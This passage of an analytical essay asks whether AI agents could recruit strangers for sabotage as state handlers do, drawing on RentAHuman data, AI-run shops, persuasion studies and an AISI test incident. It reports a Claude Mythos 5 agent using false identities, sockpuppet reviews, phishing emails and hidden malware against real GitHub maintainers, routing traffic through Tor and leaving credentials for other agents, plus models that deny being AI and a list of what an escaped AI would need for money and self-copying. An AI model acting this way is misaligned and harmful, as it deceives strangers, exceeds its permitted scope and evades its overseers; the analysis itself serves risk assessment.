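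*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour. It mostly leaves out staged tests of manipulation in favour of behaviour that turned up while researchers were studying something else. That is a sensible standard for judging what an AI would do unasked, and the TaskRabbit exchange does not meet it.

### What RentAHuman had on offer

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in February 2026. The site gives any AI agent the means to hire people, which the researchers had to supply in 2023. An agent can search for workers by skill and location, post an offer and pay through escrow, with the site holding the money until the requester approves the work.

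In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar report that they downloaded every publicly visible offer on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch, and found 303. Many offers had places for several workers, making 12,049 places in total. The site's homepage gave the same number as its "total bounties", so it was probably counting places rather than offers. The median price was $25 per worker.

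The two researchers separately labelled each offer as abusive or not, then sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Offers | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as a software engineer in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier, with GPS data attached |
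| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account (500 places) |
| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The $25 median price that the paper's abstract gives for these services is actually the median for everything on the site. In four of the six classes, the median was $13 or less. The label "reconnaissance" also overstates most of the offers in that class, since seven of the twelve asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. A more worrying offer asked workers to locate a named person in San Francisco and make contact in person.

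The site had far more applicants than work. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications in total, but their breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Even the lower total gives an average of about 99 applications per offer. The median was 29.

The paper's figures for how many applicants got work are also confused. It states that 97.4% of the offers had found at least some workers, which can't be right when more than half were still open. It seems to mistake 295 filled places for 295 filled offers. If so, workers had filled about 2.4% of the places, but another of its figures is 0.8%. Requesters had marked 37 offers as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker.

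Some requesters may have got what they wanted without paying. One of the researchers applied for an offer, followed the Instagram page it named and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this trick is common, but one trial is weak evidence, and a new site full of abandoned offers would produce similar numbers. Nobody paid Jake Reeves for the Leyton fire either.

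Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging any offer that mentions creating accounts or that moves the conversation to another app. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers, only one of which the researchers had labelled harmless. This result somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the offers and then tested them on the same offers. It also implies that at least 51 offers were harmful, but the six classes contain only 35.

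Still, rules this crude would probably have stopped much of the bulk fraud, and the site apparently had no such rules. They would be less effective against the tasks that state handlers give first. None of the seven flags a request to photograph a building, which is how Earl and Bardadim began, and a rule that did would also flag many innocent requests.

### Whether AI agents posted the offers

Of the 303 offers, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through what the researchers call programmatic channels. Requesters sent 52 of the 99 with a key that lets their own software access the site, and the other 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

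Software posted these 99 offers, but they did not necessarily come from AI agents. A person can write an offer and send it with a short script, or approve each step that an AI model takes. There may also be more than 99 automated posts, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor.

Mehta and Deshkumar found further good evidence of automation. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. Others reused nearly identical titles, or told workers to send results to an address that worked only on the requester's own computer, which no careful human would have written. But spammers were automating their posts long before AI agents existed, so none of this evidence shows that a model chose the task.

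The account names are even weaker evidence that an AI posted an offer, because anyone could have typed them. Accounts called "Claude" and "Cursor Agent" posted offers, and one called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell with the words "I need a body," which a person could also have written. The site's own label didn't help workers tell who was posting either, since it described the poster as human for 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 programmatic ones.

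The researchers report direct evidence of malicious people using RentAHuman, but only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their users had not approved. Earlier studies they cite found abuse in about 30% of the jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com, so fraudsters had little need for RentAHuman. The abusive offers are therefore mainly evidence about criminals using a new tool and provide little evidence about misaligned AI.

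### Looking for work from an AI

WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days trying to earn money on RentAHuman in February 2026 and made nothing. He asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and got no reply.

An agent called Adi accepted Rogers almost at once, for $110, to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic. Futurism reports that the delivery turned out to be a marketing stunt for a start-up, and Rogers ignored Adi's follow-up message. Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. Rogers wrote that he had had micromanagers before, but that this gave him "the ick". Software can keep sending messages without effort, but here they put off a man who had been willing to work for $5 an hour.

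Wilkins also writes, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human*, that in the site's early weeks a great many people were looking for work but agents that would hire them were hard to find. A blog post by Artificial Studio (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, which drew on a researcher who had found the site's internal data unprotected. According to the post, the data contained no completed jobs, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This summary is second-hand, and its claim that no jobs were completed is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report of an agent that paid someone to fetch beer. But it agrees with Mehta and Deshkumar that very few people were getting work.

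Liteplo gives more favorable figures in his profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, where he claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. If both accounts are right, most of that revenue must have come from something other than finished jobs.

The site was still running in October 2026, when iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described its tasks as usually brief. By early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page claimed more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of completed tasks. The services it promoted had become rather conventional. They included holding a sign on a busy corner, comparing two designs and testing an app, and human customers could order them as easily as agents could.

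Requesters on the site approve work after seeing proof of it. An agent that pays based on a picture can be deceived by the kind of staging that recruits in Israel tried, and escrow does not prevent this.

### Luna opens a shop

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, is a better test of management because an AI agent has dealt with the same few employees there for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* gives the fullest account of what followed. The shop opened in April 2026, with Luna running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

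Luna chose the name and the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone for five to fifteen minutes, and offered some of them work after one call. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers, and an employee told Pirate Wires that he was one of three people it had hired by August.

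Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because the news might drive away good candidates. Luna had a legitimate job to fill and an honest employer, but it still judged that recruiting would go better if people did not know at first that they were talking to an AI.

Luna was better at finding staff than at directing them. The day after the opening, it lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because the location menu was in alphabetical order. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale.

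Two people from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital visited in June to buy mugs. Customers have to order from Luna by telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take payment. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

The shop's human clerk works around all this. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), he says it is "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's orders to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in pictures of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He nonetheless calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees want time off.

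### The first dismissal

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. It delayed stronger action for weeks, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), or months, according to The Next Web.

Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs's own post described the episode as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", but headlines about an AI firing a human left out most of these details.

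Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna's weaknesses as a manager were therefore leniency and forgetfulness.

People did much of the work that made Luna an employer. Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. It also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that, in its words, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Accounts differ on how much else people decide. An SFGate reporter complained that humans have to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's site, says that most of Luna's daily decisions involve no human and that Luna consults "the Board" when it gets stuck.

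Some scepticism is reasonable, because Andon Labs benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees "no clear purpose" in the shop beyond marketing. In September the company announced Pion, a product that lets other people hand a business over to agents. But the embarrassing details, such as the lost rota and the forgotten policy, are probably the most reliable, because a company advertising AI managers has little reason to invent them.

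The shop had about $60,000 of its $100,000 left by September and had never made a profit. This is weak evidence about whether an AI without a sponsor could fund its own operations, because other ways of making money online might work even if a gift shop fails.

### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona placed job advertisements on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. When the café needed a barista, the agent read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers itself, Fortune reports. It gives the staff instructions over Slack.

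Mona's daily orders were erratic. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered the bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

The staff caught some of the mistakes. Willison (2026) writes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

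Business has not recovered since. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days in November 2026, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The models behind these experiments have been improving quickly, so this list of mistakes will become outdated. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December a screen in the San Francisco shop listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is far more capable than the model that lost the rota. Better models and better record-keeping can probably stop agents from forgetting policies and orders, but gullibility may last longer. In an earlier project with Anthropic, Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's offices, where staff talked it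 into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version made more money, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

### From shop work to covert tasks

Lawful hiring provides decent evidence that an AI agent can recruit people, which is the first half of a handler's job. The agents Luna and Mona wrote job advertisements, spoke to strangers by phone and persuaded some of them to turn up for work. They achieved more than Privet Bot did with the fictional Estonian created by OCCRP's reporters, and did about as much as Durruthy needed to do to get a Colombian onto a plane.

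The agents' poor management offers limited reassurance, because state handlers were poor managers too. Earl's handler lost control of the timing of the Leyton fire and Granovsky's accepted one excuse after another, but both still got fires. A handler who wants one crude act, and doesn't much mind which recruit commits it or when, can forget things and still succeed. An agent that loses a rota the day after opening would be more of a liability in an operation like the Vilnius parcels, which depended on close coordination.

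An agent doing covert work would also lose the kind of help that rescued Mona. The baristas could object to the eggs because they knew what a café was for and had nothing to fear from speaking up. Jencius, with his unexplained SIM cards, could not do the same. An agent that hides its purpose from the people it directs has to get the details right without their help, and so far agents have been worst at details.

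Luna's staff are weak evidence that people will obey an AI, because they have a contract with Andon Labs, which pays them whatever Luna does, and following Luna's requests is part of their job. The applicants on RentAHuman had no such assurance, and some of them applied for plainly dubious work. An offer to open email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications and the request for help with one-time passwords drew 79, both well above the median of 29, so the dubious nature of the work did not put people off applying. But an application takes a few seconds, some of the profiles may have been fake, and almost nobody seems to have gone on to do the work. The applicants also could not tell whether a person or an AI had posted the offer.

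None of this covers the most important step, when a recruit realises what he is being asked to do and must decide whether to go on. Stern kept hanging posters but refused to burn a forest, and his earlier obedience would not have predicted where he stopped. At that point, an AI might do worse than Anna Elena if people are reluctant to commit a crime for a machine, or better if they feel less ashamed in front of one. Researchers can't ethically test this by having an agent ask people to commit real crimes, so the evidence will have to come from safer persuasion experiments and from what agents have done to strangers without permission.

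## AI agents that deceive and persuade strangers

The clearest example of an AI agent deceiving strangers without permission comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, made 122 runs between 25 and 28 July to measure how well seven models could attack simulated company networks. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people.

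Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so this rate shouldn't be read as the chance that Mythos 5 would deceive somebody.

### One agent and two maintainers

AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. The agents could use the open internet, as a human attacker could, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so the task looked impossible to complete within its intended limits. But agents also overstepped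 in runs where they had the right instructions.

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a project that it wrongly took to be part of the challenge. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had no connection to AISI. The agent researched them, opened an account under a false identity and proposed a change that looked like an ordinary fix but hid malware. It opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who approved of the change. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names to press them to accept the change.

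Another GitHub user then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and used its second account to support the denial. Willison's blog post *Incident Report* (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to time the second message "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its verification. Later, iTnews reports, the agent replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. It also considered returning under a new identity.

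Elimelech Stern kept working for his Iranian handler partly because Jonathan, a real person who shared the income, urged him on. The July agent tried to create similar encouragement with a second account. A human handler could do this too, but software can more easily write both parts and keep them consistent.

### What nobody had asked for

AISI had not told the agent to deceive or contact anyone, but it had not forbidden this either. The security writer Bruce Schneier read the prompt, which AISI published, and concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models broke no rules and only found loopholes in them. A reader's comment under his post quotes the prompt's instruction to agents to keep trying different methods if the first one failed.

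Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar objection in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her objection explains the malware better than the emails. A human tester with the same instructions would probably have assumed that strangers were off limits, and so would not have written to them under false names. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told the magazine that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful, and that developers with billions of dollars at stake had not managed to stop them.

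AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent knew that the two maintainers were real people. In its reasoning, the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the maintainers as part of the exercise. If it thought they were characters in a test, the case is weaker evidence that it would deceive real people, but equally good evidence that it can, because the maintainers received the same emails either way.

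The agent is also a borderline example of a misaligned AI, because it pursued the goal that AISI had set but by means that AISI did not want. Still, in the July test Mythos 5 thought of using a person without being asked, at least with its filters off and a hard task to finish. The TaskRabbit test of 2023 had left open whether a model would do that.

iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got past four CAPTCHAs by itself during the AISI test. AI agents therefore no longer need people for some tasks that once required them. Agents also helped each other. One Mythos 5 agent left its login details in public for agents in other runs, with instructions on how to coordinate, and later agents found and used them. For online work, another agent may be a better accomplice than a person, since it does not need to be paid and police cannot arrest it. An agent would still need people for jobs that require physical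 presence or an authority that only a person holds, such as a maintainer's power to accept code.

### Why the attempts failed

The maintainer refused the change. The user who raised the alarm had opened the suspicious code in a purpose-built isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to this environment but got no further. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack failed because the model had set up its own server incorrectly.

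AISI stopped all the runs on 28 July, within about an hour of a security alert. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The alert came from a general monitoring system, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI found that the runs had caused no harm, but warned that in several cases it was avoided only narrowly and because somebody was vigilant. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, AISI then began searching about 40,000 earlier runs for similar conduct.

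The agent had also picked a target who was hard to persuade. Maintainers routinely check code from strangers, and GitHub lets anyone read a proposed change and object to it. A recruit on Telegram usually reads the handler's messages alone. The maintainer's refusal is therefore reassuring about software projects with careful reviewers, but it is weak evidence of how somebody like Daniil Bardadim, who was sleeping in a car and short of money, would respond to an AI that offered to pay him.

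### Persuasion against trained humans

The July agent did badly by the standard of recent experiments, in which AI models have persuaded people more effectively than trained humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain chat by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The AI or human tried to persuade them about one of ten policies, in a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with the effect of a neutral chat about something else. The AI models moved people by about 13 points.

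| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it wrote more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a chat predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims seemed to be about as persuasive as true ones.

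An AI posing as a human handler would have to accept much the same limits, because no human can type 294 words in under a second. It would no longer outperform the best human persuaders, but it could still match them. That would be more than enough to replace the handlers in the cases so far, since neither Q nor Anna Elena wrote at that level.

### Donations and petitions

In the last of these experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either. This fading is a bigger problem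 for a charity than for a handler, who may need someone to act only once and can message them again.

In an earlier pair of experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). A chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

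In the first experiment, an AI chat's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 versions of the chat. In the second, which compared eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI seems to have worked more by getting sympathisers to act than by winning over opponents.

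One of the eight strategies was commitment escalation, which means asking for small commitments first. State handlers do something similar when they start recruits on small tasks involving flyers and photographs. In conversations lasting a few minutes, the strategy raised signing by 20.6 points, barely more than the average for all eight. Handlers may gain more from it because their small tasks take days and leave recruits with something to hide.

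### Persuasion in everyday use

The researchers in these earlier studies paid all their participants to sit through a chat. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

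The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

The chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who heard the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so the lack of openings does not fully explain the small effect. Participants were also slightly more likely than people with a normal chatbot to say that theirs was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

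A handler usually asks openly for something to be done and names a price, so the open conversation is the closer comparison for recruitment. The covert result is more relevant to the fear that a popular AI assistant could gradually turn ordinary users into accomplices. It suggests that such an assistant would progress slowly and put some users off. However, the researchers had told theirs to be restrained, and a less cautious one might achieve more before people noticed.

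### A week of trust

Romance-baiting scams resemble handling an operative more closely than a survey chat does, because the scammer spends weeks building a stranger's trust online and then uses it to steer the victim towards a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) compared an AI with humans at the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, and all of them thought both were human. The AI sent short messages with small typos and realistic delays.

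The volunteers trusted the AI more than their human partners and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the humans persuaded four (18%).

With so few people, chance could explain much of that gap. The comparison was also not quite equal, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs, whereas a scammer has more practice and much more reason to try. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study could not test whether an AI can keep somebody's attention without such an agreement. The study is still decent evidence that a current AI can hold a stranger's trust for a week.

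One volunteer asked their partner about using AI and believed the partner's claim to be typing between work projects. Gressel and colleagues also instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 trials. Luna did tell some job applicants that it was an AI, but only when they asked.

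The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. The 34 they interviewed about AI, from late 2024 onwards, all said they had used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. A few senior people handled the last stage, when the victim hands over the money.

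Insiders said that gangs gave this last stage only to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep doing it for that reason. Insiders also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. These are good reasons for a gang to have been cautious in 2025, but they don't show that an AI would fail at the last stage.

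### The digital case officer

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has proposed a similar division of labour for spies. In 2025 it held workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from AI companies. *The Digital Case Officer*, the resulting paper, describes an AI that would help American agencies recruit foreign sources and could keep up hundreds of early conversations at once. A case officer is an intelligence officer who recruits and handles sources.

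SCSP illustrates the idea with a story set in 2028. An AI called MARA notices a frustrated researcher at a foreign ministry and starts a conversation on a technical message board under a false identity. After about a week, the researcher offers a secure way to stay in touch, and a human officer takes over. The officer poses as a corporate recruiter and arranges to meet the researcher in person.

The handover reflects SCSP's view that building deep personal trust "will always require a human". SCSP would also require a person to approve the choice of target, the decision to recruit and any high-risk task. It warns that a source who learned he had risked his life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

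SCSP is inconsistent about trust, however. Elsewhere in the same proposal, it imagines an AI making friendly small talk for months "until trust is established". Its case for human rapport rests largely on general claims about empathy and intuition, and on a remark by Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, about the bond between people who confide in each other. The WhatsApp experiment, though small, is some evidence against that case.

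SCSP's argument applies poorly to remote proxy recruitment, even if it holds for intelligence sources. SCSP has in mind someone with access to secrets who may have to betray his government for years. Earl burned a warehouse four days after his first task, for a handler he had never met, who then complained about his work. A handler who wants one fire needs far less rapport with the recruit and has less to fear if the recruit later feels betrayed. Human approval might prevent an agency's AI from taking a reckless risk with a source, but Wagner accepted such risks.

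### How far a donation predicts a crime

The requests in all these experiments were legal and cost little to fulfil. A participant who donated 50 pence to Save the Children was giving to a well-known charity from money he had received minutes earlier, and he decided straight after the last message. An arsonist, by contrast, has to buy petrol and travel to the site, so he has time to change his mind on the way, and he risks prison.

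Even slight effort seems to weaken the effect. In the first petition experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking up to 100 times. The AI increased the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out one of the eight petitions. They say the findings may not carry over to higher-stakes acts.

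However, a handler doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose that one person in a thousand would set a fire for a stranger, and that willingness follows a bell curve. If a conversation moved everyone by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open chat about basic income did, about three people in a thousand would be willing. If it moved them by a tenth as much, the figure would stay close to one in a thousand. The experiments don't show which shift is more realistic for arson. But even the larger one would produce fewer willing people than contacting ten times as many strangers, so an AI's ability to write to many people at once may matter more than how persuasive it is.

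In the petition results, the AI was also best at getting people to do what they already favoured. The equivalent in recruitment is probably someone like Earl, who wanted money and a fresh start and went looking for Wagner himself. An AI might be good at getting someone like him to act on a particular night. It would probably be much less effective with someone like Stern, who still refused when Anna Elena more than doubled the price.

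Evidence that an AI can get strangers to donate or sign something applies best to the first tasks that handlers set, such as photographing a building or putting up a poster. These tasks take little time and often break no obvious law, and an AI that can get a stranger to install an app could probably get somebody to do them too, especially for pay. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that the recruit knows are serious crimes.

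An AI could avoid that point by hiding what the task is. The July agent asked the maintainer to approve a small repair, not to commit a crime. Approving repairs is a maintainer's ordinary work, but this approval would have helped an attack without the maintainer deciding to take part in one. The telephone fraudsters similarly deceived Russian pensioners, who thought the fires they set would help to catch thieves. For tasks like these, the experiment on trust is a better guide than the ones on donations, because the recruit only has to believe the person giving the instructions. A courier with a sealed parcel cannot check its contents the way the maintainer could read the code.

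## What an AI would need to do what state handlers do

Current AI can already write persuasive messages, but that is only part of a handler's job. The state cases also relied, to different degrees, on money, knowledge of targets, materials, acceptance of losses and a safe haven. An AI working for a state would have all five from the start, so the comparison below covers a misaligned AI acting for itself.

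| Condition | What the state supplied | What an AI could use instead | Evidence so far | Where defenders could see or block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees for recruits, wages for recruiters | A user's card, its own earnings, or theft | Agents have had budgets far above a recruit's fee, but the money belonged to someone else | Card owners, banks, hiring sites, identity checks |
| Knowledge of targets | Orders from an intelligence service, sometimes earlier scouting | Public information, or files it can read at work | Wagner's London targets were easy to find online | Limits on what agents can read; guards and cameras at the site |
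| Materials | Hidden devices, for some attacks | Ordinary shops, or criminals with weapons | Leyton needed only petrol, the Vilnius parcels far more | Sellers, parcel carriers, couriers who report |
| Acceptance of losses | Readiness to replace recruits and deny involvement | Indifference to recruits, or spare copies of itself | Arrests did not stop Russia or Iran, but one alert ended AISI's test runs | Recruits' phones, and the companies behind the accounts |
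| Safe haven | A border that foreign police cannot cross | Stolen or foreign computers | Models have copied themselves between weak test machines | Developers, hosting companies, owners of the computers |

An AI could easily get enough money for a single job and learn about public targets. A safe haven would be much harder to get, and some of the other conditions are of little use without one.

### The price of a fire

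In May 2026 a recruiter on Telegram offered a reporter from the Polish news site Vot Tak $1,500 to burn a NATO vehicle in Lithuania. Another offered $3,000 for an attack on the office of a Ukrainian community organisation in Riga. The investigation appears in LRT English's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026). BB.LV's *In Poland, you can find arsonists* (2026) reports that an earlier Vot Tak experiment found prices of $750 to $1,500 for arson in Poland. The targets differed, so the higher offers don't necessarily mean that prices have risen.

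The $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna to open a shop would have paid for 33 attacks at the Riga price. A handler may not need the fee in advance. The recruiter OCCRP tested offered cryptocurrency only after a completed mission, and many recruits never received what they were promised.

Recruiters may cost a state more than the people they recruit. The man who wanted the vehicle burned said he earned $15,000 a month, enough to pay for ten such fires at the price he offered. He may have exaggerated to make the work sound attractive. But if the figure is roughly right, a state could save more by replacing its recruiters with AI than by cutting the fees it pays for arson.

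An AI would therefore have more trouble getting money that nobody else monitors than paying recruits. A Russian officer doesn't have to hide a recruit's fee from Moscow, but Luna would have had to hide it from Andon Labs, which could read the company card statement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that a criminal doesn't become anonymous by having an AI agent shop for him, because online services will still ask customers to prove who they are, and may ask more often once agents are common.

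### Money of its own

An AI could avoid its user's scrutiny by earning its own money. In 2024 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed how agents might keep running outside human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites that work and lists what such an agent would have to do: make money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to obstacles. The remaining gaps it lists are mainly in passing identity checks, setting up copies that last and getting past realistic security, and do not include making money.

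Later tests had similar results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 tasks related to self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computers and worse at keeping access to the computers afterwards. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this assessment may understate what they can do now.

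An agent also has to earn more than it costs to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this break-even condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs are model usage, outside tools, computer rental, transaction fees and repeats of failed attempts.

Their best example of earning is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also mention a cheap model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would keep $32 a week and need 47 weeks to save $1,500. If it cost nothing to run, it would still need seven and a half weeks. Newer agents can probably earn more, and running costs are falling quickly, so these times are likely too long. Even so, getting a budget from a trusting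 user still seems a much faster way to raise a recruit's fee than honest work.

An AI could get money faster still by stealing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an AI loose on the internet could copy North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. To pay one arsonist, an AI would need to steal only a few thousand dollars. But North Korea can keep stealing after investigators identify it, because they cannot arrest its hackers or switch off its computers. An AI without such protection might be able to steal only once.

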